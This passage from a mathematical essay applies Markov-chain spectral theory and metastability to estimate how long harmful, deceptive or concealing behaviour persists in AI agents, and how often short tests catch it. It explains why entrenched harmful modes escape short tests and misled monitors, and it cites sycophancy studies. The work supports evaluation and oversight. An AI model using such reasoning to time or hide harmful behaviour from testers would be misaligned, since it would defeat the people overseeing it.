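*Characterization of cutoff for reversible Markov chains* (Basu, Hermon and Peres, 2014) states the same result as a bound on the chance of avoiding a set. *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality* (Mossel, O'Donnell and colleagues) proves a tight bound of this kind that generalises and strengthens earlier ones. The same limit applies to a new episode, because its survival chance is also a weighted average of those t-th powers, with different weights.

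These limits can be loose. For example, the three-state chain for the agent with slips and entrenched episodes has a gap of 0.0101 and a prevalence of 1.17%.

| Quantity | True value | Limit from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean dwell time | 11.8 steps | 100 steps |
| Mean time between episode starts | 1,012 steps | 8,590 steps |
| A new episode lasts more than 100 steps | 3.7% | 37% |
| A randomly chosen harmful step is followed by 100 more | 31% | 37% |

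The limit in the last row is close to the true value because most harmful steps belong to entrenched episodes, which determine the spectral gap. The limits on per-episode averages are more than eight times the true values because most episodes are slips.

If a tester starts the run in one chosen harmful state x, the limit β^t needs an extra factor of √(π(A)/π(x)). This factor is 10 if the agent spends only 1% of its harmful time in x.

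### Waiting for harm and returning from it

The same argument works with the roles of A and the ordinary states exchanged. If the chain starts from the stationary distribution restricted to ordinary states,

chance of t steps without harm ≤ (1 − γπ(A))^t.

For reversible chains, a sharper result shows that the wait for rare harm is nearly geometric. *Relaxation times are stationary hitting times of large sets* (Hermon, 2023) recounts the inequality, which is due to Aldous and Brown. Let W be the mean remaining wait for an agent that has already run for a long time without harm. From a stationary start, the chance of seeing no harm for t steps is (1 − 1/W)^t multiplied by a factor between 1 − (relaxation time)/W and 1. If the relaxation time is 100 steps and W is 100,000, the wait is geometric to within 0.1%, so the expected remaining wait is about the same after 50,000 clean steps as after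 1,000. *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs* (Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier, 2026) refines the approximation for all reversible chains. On some highly symmetric graphs, its error terms are the squares of the original ones.

Recovery is about whether an agent that is harmful now will be harmful t steps later, including cases where it has left and come back. Here eigenvalues near −1 matter too, so the formula uses the absolute gap γ*:

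chance of being harmful t steps later ≤ π(A) + (1 − π(A))(1 − γ*)^t.

This again assumes that we start from a randomly chosen harmful step, and it is exact for a two-state chain when a + b is at most 1.

### Two chains with a prevalence of 0.1%

Two agents are harmful in one step out of a thousand. One makes isolated slips and the other has long episodes.

| | Slips | Long episodes |
|---|---|---|
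| Entry rate a | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Exit rate b | 0.999 | 0.00999 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gap | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mean dwell time | 1.001 steps | 100.1 steps |
| Mean time between episode starts | 1,001 steps | 100,100 steps |
| A 100-step test from ordinary behaviour finds harm | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmful now and also 100 steps later | 0.1% | 36.7% |

The detection chances are 1 − (1 − a)^100. The general bound gives the same values, since γπ(A) = a in a two-state chain. For a reversible chain of any size, a test of t steps that starts from typical ordinary behaviour finds harm with probability at least 1 − (1 − γπ(A))^t. That probability can't be much higher than tπ(A), because entries into the harmful mode can't outnumber harmful steps. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a 100-step test therefore finds harm at most about 10% of the time. The agent with slips comes close to that limit, and the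 agent with long episodes is about 95 times less likely to be caught.

Running many short tests does not remove the problem. If every test starts in ordinary behaviour and lasts 100 steps, the share of harmful steps across all tests converges to 0.1% for the agent with slips, but to only 0.037% for the other agent. A tester would underestimate the other agent's long-run share by a factor of 2.7, because most of its tests end before the effect of the ordinary start has worn off.

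### Relaxation time and mixing time

The relaxation time limits the mixing time from both sides. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, give the standard inequalities between them. For a reversible chain with the usual threshold of 1/4,

(relaxation time − 1) × ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ relaxation time × ln(4/π_min),

where π_min is the stationary probability of the rarest single state.

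The lower bound comes from an eigenvector f with eigenvalue λ. The mean of f is zero under the stationary distribution, and after t steps it is λ^t times the value of f at the starting state. If the chain starts in the state where |f| is largest, its total variation distance from the stationary distribution after t steps is at least |λ|^t / 2.

For the upper bound, the natural measure is the relative error P^t(x,y)/π(y) − 1, where P^t(x,y) is the chance of being in y after t steps from x. Squared and averaged over the stationary distribution, this error starts at (1 − π(x))/π(x) and shrinks by a factor of at least (1 − γ*)² per step. The total variation distance is at most half its square root:

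distance after t steps from x ≤ ½ (1 − γ*)^t √((1 − π(x))/π(x)).

This guarantee weakens as the starting state becomes rarer. For the agent with long episodes, the standard inequalities place the mixing time between 69 and 830 steps. The bound for a harmful start lowers the upper limit to 413 steps, and the true value is 138.

### Conductance and Cheeger's inequality

The conductance of a set A is its exit flow divided by its prevalence:

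Φ(A) = Q / π(A).

The conductance of a set A is the chance that a randomly chosen step inside A is followed by a step outside it. It is therefore one divided by the mean dwell time in A, and in a two-state chain the conductance of the harmful mode is b. The conductance of the whole chain, Φ*, is the smallest conductance of any set with a prevalence of at most one half. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair introduced conductance in 1988 to prove that a random walk between pairings in a graph mixes quickly.

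Cheeger's inequality connects this worst bottleneck to the gap of a reversible chain:

Φ*² / 2 ≤ γ ≤ 2Φ*.

The right-hand side restates the earlier bound on dwell time, since γ ≤ Φ(A)/(1 − π(A)) and 1 − π(A) is at least one half. The left-hand side is new, and it implies that the gap can't be too small if the chain doesn't stay in any set of states for long.

The two sides can be far apart because chains can be slow for different reasons. The agent with long episodes has Φ* = 0.00999 and a gap of 0.01. Now consider a walker on a ring of 100 points who stays put half the time and otherwise moves to a neighbouring point. The stickiest set is half the ring, with a conductance of exactly 0.01, but the gap is only 0.00099, so the relaxation time is about 1,000 steps instead of 100. A stay in one half of the ring lasts 100 steps on average, but many stays are brief crossings near the boundary,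 and a walker in the middle of that half takes much longer to leave.

A Φ* of 0.01 is consistent with a relaxation time anywhere from 50 to 20,000 steps. Exit rates from a log usually narrow the range even less, because they cover only a few labelled modes, while Φ* is a minimum over every possible set of states. A low exit rate from the harmful mode proves that the gap is small, but the gap can also be small when that rate is high.

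### What a gap leaves open

A large gap does not make harm rare. An agent with an independent 30% chance of harm at every step has a gap of 1, the same as the agent with slips in the table. For a given prevalence, a larger gap lowers the upper bound on the time between episodes, so it guarantees that harm returns sooner. Evidence that harm is rare has to come from the prevalence or the entry rate.

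A small gap may be caused by something unrelated to the harmful mode. Suppose an agent works in English or French and switches language with probability 0.0005 per step. Independently of the language, each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Because the language changes slowly, the gap of the combined chain is 0.001. This gives an upper limit of 1,001 steps on the mean harmful dwell time, but the true mean is 1.001 steps.

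Hermon proves that the relaxation time of a reversible chain equals, up to constant factors, the longest mean exit time from any set with a prevalence of at most one half, starting from a random step inside the set. The set with the longest exit time can be extremely rare. Hermon constructs a random walk on n points whose relaxation time grows like n^(2/3), although the chain leaves every set of substantial prevalence within a bounded average time. An analyst who finds a small gap still has to identify the states that cause it.

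One way to avoid irrelevant slow modes is to replace the gap with β, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix restricted to harmful states. In the bilingual agent β is 0.001, so the chance of staying harmful for t steps is at most 0.001^t, a bound that does not depend on the agent's language. For the agent with slips and entrenched episodes β is 0.99, which correctly reflects the entrenched episodes. Hermon shows that 1/(1 − β) equals, up to a constant factor, the longest mean exit time from any subset of the harmful mode. A β close to one therefore means that the agent takes a long time on average to leave some part of the harmful mode, even if the average episode is short.

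A mixing time measured from an ordinary start doesn't reflect modes rarer than its tolerance. Tightening the tolerance helps only partly. For the agent with long episodes, a tolerance of 0.0001 (a tenth of the prevalence) gives a mixing time of 230 steps from an ordinary start. By then the chance that the agent is currently harmful is close to its long-run value, but the chance that it has been harmful at any point in those 230 steps is still only 0.23%. Measuring from the worst start doesn't help. Hermon notes that for reversible chains that stay put at least half the time, the mixing time matches, up to constant factors, the longest mean time to reach a set with a prevalence of at least one half. It therefore measures how quickly the chain reaches common behaviour, and can be far shorter than the wait for rare behaviour.

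The upper bound on the mixing time grows as π_min shrinks, and π_min is at most 1/N in a chain with N states. GPT-3 has about 50,000^2048 full contexts, and for a reversible chain with that many states the bound is more than 22,000 relaxation times. With the same vocabulary and a window of a million tokens, the bound would be more than ten million relaxation times. The limits on dwell time, staying and waiting do not contain π_min, so they don't weaken as the number of states grows if γ and π(A) stay the same. They are usually the better tools for questions about one harmful mode.

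### Chains that are not reversible

Without reversibility, the bound on mean dwell time survives if the analyst replaces the gap with that of a related chain. The time reversal P* describes the settled chain played backwards:

P*(x,y) = π(y) P(y,x) / π(x).

The symmetrised chain is the average (P + P*)/2. At each step, it follows either the original chain or its time reversal, with equal probability. It is always reversible and has the same stationary distribution as the original.

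It also has the same exit flow from every set. In the original chain, entries into A balance exits from A, whether or not the chain is reversible. Playing the chain backwards turns entries into exits, so P* has the same exit flow Q, and so does the average of the two. Applying the variational formula to the symmetrised chain, with gap γ_s, gives

mean dwell time = π(A)/Q ≤ 1 / (γ_s(1 − π(A))).

Cheeger's inequality and the bound on the time between episodes carry over in the same way. The bound on staying for t steps also holds with γ_s, but its proof also needs Berger's inequality for powers of a matrix.

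Suppose the irreversible log with ordinary, harmful and refusing labels, which had 65 exits from the harmful state, contained 98,800 ordinary, 650 harmful and 550 refusing steps. The mean harmful episode then lasted 650/65 = 10 steps. Averaging each transition count with its reverse symmetrises the chain and gives 40 transitions each way between ordinary and harmful, 25 between harmful and refusing, and 30 between refusing and ordinary. The resulting gap is 0.0589, and the limit on the mean dwell time is 17.1 steps. The limit is higher than 10 because the stickiest set combines the harmful and refusing states. The agent stays away from ordinary behaviour for 17.1 steps on average, often passing from harm to refusal before it returns.

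Recovery and mixing need a different quantity. Jerison (2013), in *General mixing time bounds for finite Markov chains*, bounds the mixing time of a general chain by its absolute gap and its number of states, and gives an example showing that the number of states has to appear. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, introduced the pseudo-spectral gap to play the part that the ordinary gap plays for reversible chains. To compute it, combine k steps of the chain with k steps of its time reversal. The combined chain is reversible, so it has an ordinary spectral gap. Divide that gap by k, and take the largest result over all k:

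γ_ps = maximum over k ≥ 1 of (1/k) × gap of (P*)^k P^k.

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, give the corresponding bounds on the mixing time:

1/(2γ_ps) ≤ mixing time ≤ (ln(1/π_min) + 2 ln 2 + 1) / γ_ps.

They also mention a small chain that shows why a single step (k = 1) is not enough. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to state 1 or back to itself with equal probability. The stationary probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. State 2 can only be reached from state 1, so an observer who sees the state after one step can tell with certainty whether the chain began in state 1. The combined chain for k = 1 therefore has a gap of zero, even though the original chain mixes in three steps.

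With k = 2 the combined chain has a gap of 0.590, which gives 0.295 after dividing by 2. With k = 3 the result is 0.274, and for larger k it can't exceed 1/4, because the combined chain's gap is at most one. So γ_ps = 0.295, and the bounds place the mixing time between 1.7 and 12.8 steps.

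## Identifying modes that are long-lived but rarely visited

A small spectral gap can have a cause unrelated to harm, as the bilingual agent showed. To identify a harmful mode that is long-lived but rarely visited, an analyst also needs the other slow eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues proved the central theorem in *Metastability and Low Lying Spectra in Reversible Markov Chains* (2000). In a reversible chain with well-separated timescales, each metastable mode has its own eigenvalue, which gives the mean length of a stay, and its own eigenvector, which shows which states belong to the mode.

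The theorem uses the matrix 1 − P, where 1 is the identity matrix and P is the transition matrix. Its eigenvalues are one minus those of P, so slow processes have eigenvalues near zero. The smallest eigenvalue above zero is the spectral gap.

### One small eigenvalue for each mode

Bovier and colleagues define metastability by comparing two probabilities. They pick one representative state from each mode and require that:

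- from any state, the chain has at least a chance s of reaching some representative before it returns to where it started;
- from any representative, the chain has at most a chance e of reaching a given other representative before it returns, and e is far smaller than s.

The valley of a representative contains the states from which the chain is most likely to reach that representative first. The exit time is how long the chain, starting at the representative, takes to reach another representative with a higher stationary probability. The theorem also assumes that the escape probabilities of different modes differ greatly and that one representative has a far higher stationary probability than the rest.

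In the limit where the timescales are infinitely far apart, the mean exit time is

1 / (r × escape probability),

where r is the share of the valley's stationary probability that belongs to the representative itself. One eigenvalue of 1 − P equals one divided by this mean exit time. The most common mode has no more stable mode to move to, so its eigenvalue is zero. All eigenvalues that don't belong to a metastable mode are much larger. The eigenvector's value at any state is the chance of reaching the mode's representative before a more stable one, so it is close to 1 inside the valley and close to 0 almost everywhere else. Finally, exit times are exponential: the chance that a stay lasts more than t times the mean is e^(−t).

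The approximation is close for the earlier agent with two variants of harm, deception and concealment, even though the separation is only moderate. If deception represents the harmful mode, r = 1/2. From deception, the agent returns directly to ordinary behaviour with probability 0.01. It switches to concealment with probability 0.4, and from there it reaches ordinary behaviour before deceiving again with probability 0.01/0.41 ≈ 0.0244. The escape probability is therefore 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.0244 ≈ 0.0198, and the formula gives a mean exit time of 101 steps. The true value is 100, and the relaxation time calculated earlier was 99. The eigenvector is 1 for both variants and −0.01 for ordinary behaviour.

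The exit rate measured from real logs depends on what counts as an exit. In a shorter companion paper, *Metastability and Small Eigenvalues in Markov Chains*, Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues point out that the exact link between eigenvalues and exit times would fail if an exit meant only reaching the border between two modes. Suppose an agent sometimes pauses its harmful plan for a step and resumes it after half of these pauses. The mean time to settled ordinary behaviour is then about twice the mean time to the first pause. An analyst who counts every pause as an exit will get an exit rate about twice as high as the one that matches the eigenvalue.

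### Why exits are memoryless, and what survives without reversibility

*Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* (Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues, 2018) explains why the time a chain takes to leave a metastable mode is approximately exponential. The chain makes many small excursions, and nearly all of them end with a return to the mode's typical state, where it starts again with no memory of earlier attempts. It leaves only when a single excursion takes it out of the mode. The number of attempts is therefore geometric with a tiny success probability, which is almost the same as exponential.

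This argument doesn't require the chain to be reversible. The theorem needs a reference state inside the mode, a target outside it, and a number of steps R within which the chain very probably reaches one or the other from any starting state. If R is small compared with the mean exit time, the exit time is close to exponentially distributed. In the example above, an agent engaged in concealment reaches either deception or ordinary behaviour within 10 steps 99.5% of the time, and the mean exit time is 100 steps. The theorem doesn't use the stationary distribution, which analysts rarely know.

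The link between eigenvalues and exit times is weaker for irreversible chains, and Bovier and colleagues describe the available results as less precise. The eigenvalues can also be complex. Suppose an agent cycles through ordinary, harmful and refusing modes in that order, leaving each with probability 0.01 per step. The eigenvalues of P are 1 and 0.985 ± 0.0087i. There are still three eigenvalues near 1 for the three long-lived modes, but the complex pair has no real eigenvectors from which to identify the modes.

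One remedy is to replace eigenvectors with Schur vectors, which are real and orthogonal and exist for every transition matrix. *Computing the minimal rebinding effect for non-reversible processes* (2020) describes *GenPCCA*, a clustering method that groups states using Schur vectors and gives the same result as the eigenvector method when the chain is reversible. *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics* (2026) mentions singular vectors as another option.

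Symmetrising the chain is easier and preserves the mean dwell time of every mode. But it would make the cycling agent move in either direction with equal probability, hiding that refusal always follows harm. For this reason, *Mixed-Integer Programming for Cycle Detection in Non-reversible Markov Processes* (2016) warns against replacing a matrix with the nearest reversible one.

### A slow mode that is not the harmful one

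The analyst looks for a gap between the slow eigenvalues and the rest, uses the eigenvectors to see which states each slow process separates, and then checks that the dwell times are memoryless. Suppose an agent has three modes: ordinary behaviour, harmless repetition (such as rereading the same files) and harmful behaviour. It moves from ordinary behaviour to harmless repetition with probability 0.0005 per step and to harmful behaviour with probability 0.0001. It leaves harmless repetition with probability 0.001 per step and harmful behaviour with probability 0.2, always returning to ordinary behaviour.

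In the long run, the agent spends 66.6% of its steps in ordinary behaviour, 33.3% in repetition and 0.033% in harm. The table lists the eigenvalues of P, with each eigenvector scaled so that its largest value is 1.

| Eigenvalue | Relaxation time of the process | Ordinary | Repetition | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9985 | 667 steps | −0.500 | 1 | −0.504 |
| 0.7999 | 5 steps | −0.0005 | 0.000003 | 1 |

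The gap is obvious, since one process has a timescale of 667 steps and the next has a timescale of 5. The slow eigenvector has nearly the same value for ordinary and harmful behaviour and a different value for repetition, so the slow process is movement into and out of repetition. The last eigenvector separates harmful behaviour from everything else, and its timescale of 5 steps matches the mean length of a harmful episode, 1/0.2.

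An analyst who used only the gap of about 0.0015 would have very loose limits:

| Quantity | True value | Limit from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harmful dwell time | 5 steps | 667 steps |
| Mean time between harmful episode starts | 15,005 steps | 2.0 million steps |
| A harmful step is followed by 50 more | 0.001% | 93% |

By the definition above, the harmful mode isn't metastable on the slow timescale. The two representatives are ordinary behaviour and repetition. From harm, the agent has a 0.2 chance of reaching a representative before its next harmful step. From either representative, it has at most a 0.001 chance of reaching the other before returning to where it started. The first probability is at least 200 times the second, so the conditions hold, and harm is an unusual state in the valley of ordinary behaviour.

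The example also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Repetition lasts 1,000 steps on average, so its eigenvalue should be about 0.001, but it is 0.0015. The eigenvalue is close to the sum of the entry and exit rates, and the entry rate isn't negligible here because repetition takes up a third of all steps. For a mode that occupies 1% of steps, the error would be about 1%.

Now suppose harmful behaviour also has an exit rate of 0.001, so that both modes last equally long. The nonzero eigenvalues of 1 − P are 0.001 and 0.0016, and neither eigenvector isolates harm:

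| Eigenvalue of 1 − P | Ordinary | Repetition | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 1 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The first eigenvector separates ordinary behaviour from the other two modes, and the second separates those two from each other, so both are needed to identify all three. If each state is plotted using its values in the two eigenvectors as coordinates, the three modes lie at the corners of a triangle. In a larger chain, the states of each metastable mode would cluster near one corner. PCCA+, the standard clustering method for reversible chains, uses this structure to combine the slow eigenvectors into membership scores, one for each mode.

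Some slow chains have no metastable modes. The walker on a ring of 100 points has relaxation times of about 1,014, 254, 113 and 64 steps, each occurring twice, and the rest keep shrinking gradually. Because the sequence has no clear break, any division of the ring into modes would be arbitrary. If an agent's eigenvalues follow this pattern, perhaps because its behaviour drifts as the context grows, an analyst shouldn't divide that behaviour into modes.

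### Checking the modes against a log

Eigenvalues estimated from a log depend on the lag, the number of steps between the two observations in each counted transition. If λ(k) is an eigenvalue estimated at lag k, the implied timescale is

−k / ln λ(k).

For a true Markov chain it is the same at every lag. A timescale that keeps rising means that the labels hide something slower. The agent with slips and entrenched episodes, whose log records only "ordinary" or "harmful", shows the effect clearly:

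| Lag | Implied timescale |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 11 steps |
| 10 steps | 37 steps |
| 50 steps | 74 steps |
| 100 steps | 85 steps |
| 200 steps | 91 steps |

The estimated timescale rises gradually towards the true value of just under 99 steps as the lag increases, because the slips dominate the estimate at short lags but their effect fades at longer ones.

Researchers who simulate proteins use this check routinely. *Exploration of the Misfolding Mechanism of Transthyretin Monomer* starts with 200 small states and finds that the implied timescales level off at a lag of about 3 nanoseconds. It identifies four slow processes, which make five modes when the one with eigenvalue 1 is included. The paper notes that level timescales don't prove the Markov property, because the eigenvectors might still change with the lag, so it also compares the chain's predictions at longer lags with the simulations,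 as in the two-step check on reasoning models described earlier.

Dwell times provide a simpler test. In a long-lived memoryless mode, the standard deviation of the dwell time is about equal to the mean. For the agent with slips and entrenched episodes, the dwell time in harm has a mean of 11.8 steps and a standard deviation of 43, so the states labelled harmful can't form a single metastable mode. The test can only rule modes out. In the three-mode example, harm is a single state, so its dwell times are memoryless, but they average only 5 steps.

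Repetition in real language models may fail the test. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) studied how GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, escape from loops of repeated text. The chance of escape depends on the sampling temperature and on how far the repeated token's score exceeds that of the next-best token. This lead grows as the loop continues and then levels off, so at a fixed temperature the model becomes less likely to escape the longer it repeats itself, until the exit rate settles. If harmful behaviour reinforced itself through the context in the same way, an estimate based on its early exit rate would be too low for how long episodes last.

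### When the slowest eigenvalue misleads

*Simple Conditions for Metastability of Continuous Markov Chains* (Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith, 2018) proves that, for chains with increasingly separated modes, the logarithm of the spectral gap approximately matches the logarithm of the exit rate from the stickiest mode. Even in these chains, the gap can still differ from the exit rate of the stickiest known mode by a constant factor such as ten.

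They also list four ways it can fail, and each has a plausible counterpart in an AI agent. The chain may mix very slowly in some remote region, such as contexts full of corrupted text. It may enter a mode at an unusual point and get stuck there, as an agent might if it stopped a harmful task but was left with a half-deleted repository. Movement between modes may be nearly periodic. A group of modes may also be harder to leave than any single one, like the harmful and refusing states in the earlier log. In that case, the analyst should merge the group and check again.

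The time a system takes to leave a mode can grow extremely fast as the modes narrow. Mangoubi and colleagues consider a sampler that moves between two bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. Crossing from one to the other takes roughly e^(1/(2σ²)) steps, which is about 3,000 when σ = 0.25 and about 270,000 when σ = 0.2. After a modest change to a system, testers can therefore fail to see it leave a mode that it previously left many times during testing.

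### A worked precedent from server failures

Cloud engineers use the word "metastable" for outages that continue after their cause has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models these outages with Markov chains and defines the modes by escape probabilities, much as Bovier and colleagues do. In its main example, a server can handle 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. Clients retry up to three times if they get no answer within 9 seconds. Ten minutes after a simulated 200-second burst of 20 requests per second, the queue is still full because requests keep timing out and the retries add more work.

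The chain's state consists of the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to be retried. Beyond about 65 queued requests, the most likely moves lead to a longer queue. Without retries, the same server has no metastable mode, and a full queue drains in a time proportional to its length. Cutting arrivals to 8 per second also lets the server recover quickly.

The example separates what starts a mode from what keeps it going. By analogy, a malicious message might start harmful behaviour in an agent and a note in its memory might sustain it, in which case removing the message would not end the episode. The analogy does not show how often agents behave like this, but it is a reason to look for the sustaining mechanism and add it to the state.

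Alvaro and colleagues knew exactly how the simulated server worked, but they still had to calibrate the chain against simulation runs. The fitted timeout was 10.54 seconds, compared with the actual 9. Without calibration, predicted recovery times could be far off. Modelling an AI agent should be at least as hard, since nobody can write down its transition rules in advance.

### Traps in a masked language model

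*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of metastability in a language model. The experiments used BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. Each step hid one randomly chosen token and replaced it with a token sampled from BERT's predictions for that position. Because the text keeps its length and each step depends only on the current text, the process is a Markov chain on a finite set of states.

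They prove one theorem about fast mixing and one about slow escape. For fast mixing, let α measure how strongly the tokens influence each other. For each position, add up the largest changes, in total variation distance, that altering each other token can make to BERT's predictions there. The highest total over all positions is α. If α is below 1, then for a text of n tokens

mixing time ≤ n/(1 − α) × (ln n + ln(1/tolerance)).

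The proof runs two copies of the chain, always updates the same position in both, and makes the new tokens agree as often as possible. The expected number of differences between the texts then shrinks at every step. With n = 14, α = 0.94 and a tolerance of 1/4, the chain mixes within about 940 steps. But Sana and colleagues estimate that α falls below 1 only at temperatures above 10, where BERT writes nonsense. In their experiments, however, fast mixing began at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2.

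The slow-escape theorem concerns a set of texts in which any token whose change could lead out of the set is BERT's first choice. Suppose this token's score exceeds that of every alternative leading out by at least Δ. At temperature T, each such alternative has probability at most e^(−Δ/T). With V tokens in the vocabulary,

chance of leaving per step ≤ V × e^(−Δ/T).

If the set has a stationary probability of at most one half, the mixing time is at least e^(Δ/T)/(4V). Neither theorem requires reversibility.

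To look for such traps, Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains of 10,000 steps each at temperature 1. They flagged periods when the meaning of the text, as measured by a separate embedding model, hardly changed over 300 steps. They found 17 traps, which lasted between 150 and 4,950 steps. The mean was 671 steps, or about 400 without the longest trap. Together the traps took up about 4% of all steps, so they fit "long-lived but rarely visited" fairly well.

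Only 4 of the 17 traps met the theorem's condition. The longest was a string of 15 full stops with a margin Δ of 7.46. The theorem guarantees a mixing time of at least 0.014 steps for it, but the chain stayed there for 4,950. The bound is weak because it treats all of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens as equally likely as the best alternative. The margin would have to be about 20 to guarantee 4,950 steps. BERT gave every full stop a probability of at least 0.997, so a step changes the string at most 0.3% of the time. This direct calculation gives a much stronger bound, with the exact string lasting at least 333 steps on average.

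Each of the other 13 traps contained at least one token that wasn't BERT's first choice, but some still lasted more than 1,000 steps. Sana and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding tokens, which keep each other from changing. One chain spent over 3,000 steps moving among four traps that shared a template about population density. An analyst who studied each of the four separately would underestimate how long the chain stayed with that template.

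A snapshot at the end of a run can miss a mode the chain visits often. In another experiment, Sana and colleagues started 50 chains with texts on health, sport, science, food or technology. After 10,000 steps, the average score for political content exceeded the level expected by chance for only one of the five starting topics, but 46 of the 50 chains had exceeded that level at some point.

These results show that a trained language model can have long-lived traps that nobody designed. They don't test the memoryless law, because most of the traps were different texts, each seen once. The detection rule is also biased toward long stays. BERT's chain isn't reversible, either. Sana and colleagues changed two tokens in both orders and compared the products of the probabilities along the two routes, which amounts to the loop test used earlier on the three-label agent. The products would be equal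 in a reversible chain, but across five models that fill in hidden words, they typically differed by a factor of about two.

The durations don't carry over to an AI agent. BERT's chain can revise any token at any time, so it can leave a text and later return to it. An agent adds to its context, and as Farid notes, a growing context never returns to an earlier state. Users and tools also keep adding new material, which may push an agent out of a trap or hold it there. A step in BERT's chain replaces one token, whereas an agent's step may be a whole message or an action with lasting effects. The closest real systems are text-diffusion models, which also write by repeatedly filling in hidden tokens.

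Agents that repeatedly revise a single item are an intermediate case. Song and colleagues tested reversibility with a word task in which Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". They compare this to a physical system trapped at low temperature.

### Reasoning as clusters joined by rare steps

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to models that reason step by step before answering. Each state is a statement, such as a line of algebra. Easy steps connect statements within a dense cluster, and hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare links between clusters. The paper is mathematical and doesn't measure these clusters in a real model.

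There are K clusters of roughly M states each. The chain mixes quickly inside every cluster and spreads its time there fairly evenly. Only a few states in each cluster have links to other clusters, and each such link has a probability proportional to a small number ε. If the answer lies about K hard steps away and ε is small enough, the expected time to reach it is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

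K × M / ε.

Within a cluster, the chain spends about 1/M of its time at a state with a link out, and from there it follows the link with probability about ε. Leaving a cluster therefore takes about M/ε steps, and the chain must do so about K times to reach the answer. With M = 100, ε = 0.00001 and K = 10, leaving one cluster takes around 10 million steps and reaching the answer takes around 100 million. Raising ε tenfold cuts both numbers by a factor of ten, and Kim and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can achieve such an increase in their model by rewarding the rare links.

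The paper doesn't discuss harm, so applying it to harm is an inference. If one of the clusters contained harmful plans, the same formula would suggest that the wait before entering it depends on how often the agent reaches a state with a link to it and on the probability of taking that link. Testers could shorten the wait by starting runs at states with such a link. Training that rewards rare, useful leaps might also make harmful leaps more likely if the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Every cluster in the model takes about equally long to leave, so the model doesn't describe harmful clusters that are hard to enter but easy to leave.

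They also show that a learner that sees only a limited neighbourhood of the states along a reasoning path can't efficiently tell a rare link between clusters from an equally rare step within one. By extension, an improbable step in a transcript isn't good evidence that an agent has changed mode. Monitors can learn more by running the agent many times from that point and checking whether it soon returns to its earlier behaviour.

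Kim and colleagues consider reversibility unrealistic for language and reasoning models, and their proofs use the pseudo-spectral gap instead. Song and colleagues found nearly reversible dynamics, but in much narrower tasks, so the two positions are compatible. Kim and colleagues also construct a simplified chain whose states are whole clusters, and this chain is nearly reversible however the rare links are arranged. The simplified chain preserves the probability of eventually reaching one cluster from another, but not the order of moves. An agent's underlying behaviour may therefore run in one direction even when a coarse model of it passes a reversibility test.

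## Measuring how long a behaviour persists in conversations

The traps in BERT came from a chain that keeps editing one text. For chat models, the main evidence on persistence comes from conversations in which each turn has one label. The second eigenvalue is easy to calculate from these labels, but whether earlier behaviour causes later behaviour is harder to tell, because a run of similar questions can produce the same pattern.

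### From labels to an eigenvalue

Suppose a conversation has twelve answers, labelled O for ordinary or H for harmful:

O O O H H O O O O O H O

It contains 11 transitions: six from O to O, two from O to H, one from H to H and two from H to O. The analyst adds up these counts over all conversations, leaving out the jump from the end of one conversation to the start of the next. A made-up log of 100 conversations with 20 answers each has 1,900 transitions:

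| Present turn | Next: ordinary | Next: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,520 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Harmful | 75 | 225 | 300 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives an entry rate of a = 80/1,600 = 0.05 and an exit rate of b = 75/300 = 0.25. The trace of the matrix is the sum of the two chances of staying put, 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to its trace, and one eigenvalue of a transition matrix is always 1. With two states, therefore,

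second eigenvalue = trace − 1 = 0.70.

The gap is 0.30, the relaxation time is 3.3 turns and the mean episode lasts 4 turns. The second eigenvalue, 0.70, is the chance of harm after a harmful turn (75%) minus the chance after an ordinary one (5%). If the previous label made no difference, the eigenvalue would be 0 and the trace would be 1. *Persistence in Complex Systems* (2022) measures persistence as half the trace, which would then be 0.5.

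Counting transitions also handles episodes that are still going when the conversation ends, since they add to the number of stays but not to the number of exits. Averaging the lengths of only the completed episodes would underestimate the dwell time, because long episodes are more likely to be cut off.

The exit rate is less certain than the entry rate because it is estimated from only 300 turns. Its standard error is 0.025, compared with 0.005 for the entry rate, and the 95% interval for the trace runs from about 1.65 to 1.75. That interval treats all transitions as equally informative. If conversations differ from each other, resampling whole conversations and recalculating the trace each time is safer. Rarer modes need other methods, because a log may contain hardly any harmful turns.

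### Traces in open and closed models

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi and colleagues applied this estimator to three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and six datasets. Two datasets use factual questions to test for hallucination, which here means any wrong answer. Two contain requests that a model should arguably refuse. The last two test for sycophancy. In S-neg, a confident user suggests a wrong answer and the model may go along with it. In S-pos, an unsure user suggests the right answer and the model may fail to confirm it.

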